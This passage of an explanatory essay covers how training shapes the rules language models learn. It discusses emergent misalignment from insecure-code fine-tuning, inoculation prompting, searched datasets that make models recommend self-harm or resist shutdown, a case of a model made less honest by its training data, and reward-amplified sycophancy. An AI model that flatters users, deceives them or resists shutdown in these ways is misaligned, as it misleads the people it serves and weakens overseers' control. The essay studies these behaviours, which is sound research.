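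These findings count against the idea that a model looks up "evil" in a numbered list and applies it everywhere. They count much less against the broader claim that pretraining determines which rules are easy to learn. In the experiment with invented symbols, one kind of answer had been right throughout the network's earlier training, so switching between the two kinds everywhere may have been easier than making an exception. The language models learned from human text what counts as "similar" to the training data. The rule they learned is probably closer to "answer requests like these harmfully" than to either "write insecure code" or "be evil".

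### Changing or predicting the rule

If a model learns a broad rule because that rule is a simple explanation of the examples, giving it another explanation should change what it learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure code, with an added instruction telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When they removed the instruction after training, the model very rarely misbehaved. Insecure code is what one would expect from such an assistant, so the model could fit the examples without changing much about how it behaves when the instruction is absent.

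*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports from earlier research that the method works better if the instruction already makes the untrained model behave in the unwanted way. We should expect this if the instruction has to account for the examples. But telling the model "You are evil" after training easily brought the bad behaviour back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some extent. The method had changed when the model applied the rule more than whether it learned it.

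They also knew which trait to name, and people are poor at guessing this in advance. Ye and colleagues used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause a model to behave in some unrelated way, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Most of the search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 150 examples at a time, yet many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and on models from other developers. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict which behaviour each of 64 datasets would produce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

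Because the search was designed to find surprises, these figures don't measure how often ordinary training data has such effects. But Ye and colleagues cite one real case, a dataset for teaching business skills that was used in training Claude Opus 4.7 and turned out, after the model's release, to have made it less honest.

### Approval instead of truth

Developers usually use human ratings to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The developers want helpful and truthful answers, but an obvious proxy is "answers that people approve of". A model that had learned this proxy would tend to agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius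 Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes sycophancy worse. Take a user who has stated a false belief, and suppose for simplicity that every answer agreeing with the user gets one reward and every answer correcting the user gets another. If d is the extra reward for agreeing and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, then

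new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βd)

Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.25. With β = 1 and d = 1, training raises the odds to about 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With d = −1, it agrees only 8% of the time. If the model initially agreed once in a thousand answers, training with d = 1 would raise that to less than three in a thousand. Such training therefore amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in the reward, and it can change the agreement rate most where the model was unsure to begin with.

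Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. When they scored these answers with publicly available reward models, the agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

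A pure approval rule would lead to correction on most of the questions only if people usually approve of being corrected, which they may well do when the facts are clear. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it does show that the reward often matches the intended concept and departs from it in predictable places, much as the labels did when the engineers mistook good actors for happy people.

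The ratings appear to be the main cause of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared mistakes are important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers.

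Sycophancy is therefore good evidence for the argument about labeller models but poor evidence that simplicity favours the proxy, because the ratings themselves reward agreement and so the two rules don't fit them equally well. Model size doesn't settle the question either. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that some studies found more sycophancy in larger models, but that the trend depends on the model family, the ratings and the test.

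*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives an explanation of sycophancy that does depend on the learner's concepts. It describes a learner that has only one scale for what people prefer, so it can't represent honesty separately from agreement. Such a learner would become sycophantic if the ratings favoured agreement, but real language models seem able to represent the two separately. Shapira and colleagues cite work in which a simple probe detected agreement from a model's internal state, and penalising agreement in the reward made the answers less sycophantic.

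Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty, applied only when the user is wrong, that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. To use it, developers would need a detector that reliably recognises agreement, even when it is only implied. If the detector missed some forms of agreement, training could favour answers that support the user's mistake by leaving out the facts that contradict it.
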